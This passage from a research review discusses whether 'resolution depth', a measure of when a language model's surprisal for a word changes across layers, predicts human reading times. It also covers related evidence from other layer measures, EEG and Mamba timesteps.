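Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, came closest to testing an effort measure on readers. They asked whether people read a word more slowly if a model's prediction of it changes late in the stack, even when its final surprisal is the same. Their "resolution depth" is the average position of the changes in surprisal, weighted by size:

D = Σ vᵢ·|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|,

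where sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i and vᵢ = (i − ½)/L. In a four-layer model, D is 0.125 if all the change happens in the first layer and 0.875 if it all happens in the last.

The comparison used ten models and eight sets of English reading data with 81,957 words in total. The baseline regression included final surprisal, entropy and surprisal at the best single layer, and was scored on held-out texts. Adding D for the current and previous words raised the log-likelihood by 0.00026 nats per word (p = 0.001). This improvement is about 2 percent of the gain from final surprisal and corresponds to roughly 0.05 percent of the remaining variance. It disappeared when the order of the layers was shuffled before computing D.

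The evidence that the result holds across texts is weaker. The gain depended on one dataset for GPT-2 and on a different one for Pythia. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of possible ones, the average gain was 0.07, with a 95 percent interval from −0.42 to 0.56. This is partly because extra coefficients make predictions worse in small datasets. The average gain over shuffled layers, which add the same number of coefficients, was 0.23, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

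Measures closer to the usual effort measures did worse. Prediction depth, a settling depth based on surprisal, and the layer with the largest drop in surprisal added almost nothing. A word's average surprisal over the layers, which is close to an area under the curve, added 0.14, but it hardly depends on the order of the layers. Once this average was in the regression, D added only 0.10, which could be chance (p = 0.067). Much of the useful information may therefore lie in what the middle layers predict, regardless of when the prediction settles.

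Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations for their result. Human expectations may differ from the predictions of any single layer, so that a blend of layers estimates them better. Or people may take longer on a word because predicting it requires more computation. They propose testing these explanations by varying the computation while keeping the word's probability fixed. For example, a word could be equally predictable in two texts, but follow from the word just before it in one and only from several facts stated earlier in the other.

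### Agreement without a shared process

The same inputs can be hard for people and models because both learned from similar material. Chicago appears in the news more often than Springfield, so people recall it more easily and a model gives it a higher probability. CoM could therefore predict human hesitation even if a person's memory and a transformer's layers had nothing else in common.

Layers are also a poor stand-in for time, because a given layer takes about as long for an easy word as for a hard one. The best-fitting depth changes with the reader and the sentence. Hayakawa and Saggion found that, in 10 of 12 models, the layers that best fit first-pass gaze were deeper for people with small vocabularies than for people with large ones. They also cite a 2026 study by Kuribayashi and others in which shallower layers better fit ordinary reading and deeper layers better fit the reading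 of difficult sentence structures.

Even when a deep layer matches brain activity well, the match may not reflect how the reader processes the current word. In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, a 2026 study of brain recordings, deeper layers made it easier to identify the passage a person was reading, but not the individual word.

Measures that don't involve depth can also predict reading times. Mamba, a type of non-transformer model, has an internal step size that varies with the input. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) found that the step size in one layer explained up to 22 percent of the variance in reading times, and that some layers' step sizes still improved predictions after the researchers added the usual predictors.

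A stronger test of whether people and the model share a process would compare the errors they make when interrupted. Researchers could give people very little time to name each state's capital and see which states they get wrong. If the model's early layers favoured the wrong city for the same states, after controlling for how common the names are, the resemblance would be harder to attribute to similar material alone.

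Resolution depth could help predict human behaviour even if models and people don't share a process. A designer of reading materials, for example, could use it to flag words that may slow readers down, whatever causes the delay. But it would have to improve predictions for new texts and new people enough to justify reading out every layer. Riccio and Maturo's gain on new texts is small, and Hayakawa and Saggion also found only limited improvements from choosing a better layer. Hu and colleagues' Bayes factors compare regressions on the same questions, so they don't show how well CoM or TTD would predict responses to new ones.
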